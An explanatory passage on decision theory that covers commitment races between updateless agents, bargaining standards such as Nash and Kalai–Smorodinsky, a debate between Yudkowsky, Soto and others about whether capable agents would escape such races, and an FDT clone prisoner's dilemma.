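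*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version with money. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows only that the other player is a UDT agent that predicts very well writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1. The player who knows less about the other gets $9, which gives both players a reason to commit before finding out too much.

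### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) named this danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He discusses "consequentialists", agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and don't care whether someone's past bullying created their present options. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. Who counts as first depends on whether an agent has already learned of the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time.

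*The Commitment Races problem* describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. The sooner an agent does this, the more it can influence others, but the less it has thought about what it is committing to. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. When the two systems meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

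The two standards can give quite different splits. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide, but Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so they get $50 each. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each gets two-thirds of their maximum, which is $66.67 for Ann and $33.33 for Ben. If each holds out for the standard that favours them, believing they are resisting a bully, their demands add up to $116.67, which is more than the $100 available.

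Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent may not see this coming, because it is under pressure to commit before it has had time to become wise. He doesn't think disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

A commitment works only if the other side finds out about it. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see that an opponent has thrown away the steering wheel, so the opponent gains nothing by doing it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) relied on a similar idea, that an agent can resist influence by committing before it simulates the other agent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might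 stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### Would capable agents find a way out?

Yudkowsky thinks only agents acting foolishly would get into commitment races. Suppose he and another player have $10 to divide. He considers $5 each fair, but the other player demands $6 and says neither will get anything if he refuses. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get just under $5 on average, less than a fair demand would have brought, no matter how early they committed to the $6. Yudkowsky would get about $3.33 on average instead of the $4 he could have by always agreeing, so this policy also accepts a loss to remove the reason for the demand.

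It would also reduce the conflict between Ann and Ben. If Ann demands $66.67 and Ben thinks she should have $50, he agrees with a probability just under 75%. They usually reach a deal, but some money is still wasted, since Ann averages about $50 and Ben about $25.

Soto objects that the other player can use the same method one level up. That player can discourage Yudkowsky's standard of fairness by punishing him according to how far it is from their own. Each policy works well if the opponent adapts to it and badly if the opponent has already fixed a policy meant to make others adapt. Which case an agent considers more likely depends on its prior, and Soto sees no reason why different agents should start with similar priors. He puts the chance that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily below 50%.

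Greater intelligence may not solve the problem, because smarter agents may find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than their share. Soto compares the problem to Go, where a more capable player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently capable agents would not reward an opponent for reasoning one level higher, and would refuse its offers if it tried to gain that way. Soto pointed out that refusing a bad offer leaves the refusing agent worse off too. In another discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution should look like. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, is less sure that a good solution exists.

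Kokotajlo is more hopeful than his essay or Dai's doubts might suggest. Aggressive commitments are attractive only if most opponents will give in to them. In the Chicken example, daring stops being the better policy once about 18% of drivers have committed to it. Kokotajlo expects many real agents to have some built-in resistance to exploitation, as people do. He also expects that an agent could put off thinking about its rivals' commitments until it understood bargaining better. Others have proposed a waiting period during which either side can withdraw a commitment after seeing the other's, but this would help only if both sides adopted the rule before they began racing to commit.

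### A twin in a different role

Even copies may fail to coordinate if they have different roles. A critic of FDT describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact clone, in which one is told that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate. The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position. For example, with the guard's payoff first:

| | Inmate cooperates | Inmate defects |
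|---|---|---|
| Guard cooperates | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Guard defects | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Like UDT 1.0, FDT's published formula evaluates only the action for the agent's own observation. The decision function's output for "guard" doesn't logically determine its output for "inmate", so each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own. Both defect and get 2 and 1, although cooperating would have given them 3 and 2. An FDT agent that knew it was about to be cloned would therefore want to replace FDT, so FDT lacks self-endorsement on this problem.

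Choosing a whole policy fixes the problem. Before learning its role, the agent is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate. Cooperating in both roles is worth 2.5 on average, cooperating in only one is worth 2, and defecting in both is worth 1.5. UDT 1.1 therefore cooperates in both, and so does the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer. The critic accepted this when a reader pointed it out.

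The repair works because both clones run the same search from the same prior. Two agents with different goals or knowledge run different searches, so neither can assume that the other's policy will match its own. Their reasoning may still be similar enough that one's cooperation makes the other's more likely, but each has to judge how similar it is, and their judgments may differ.
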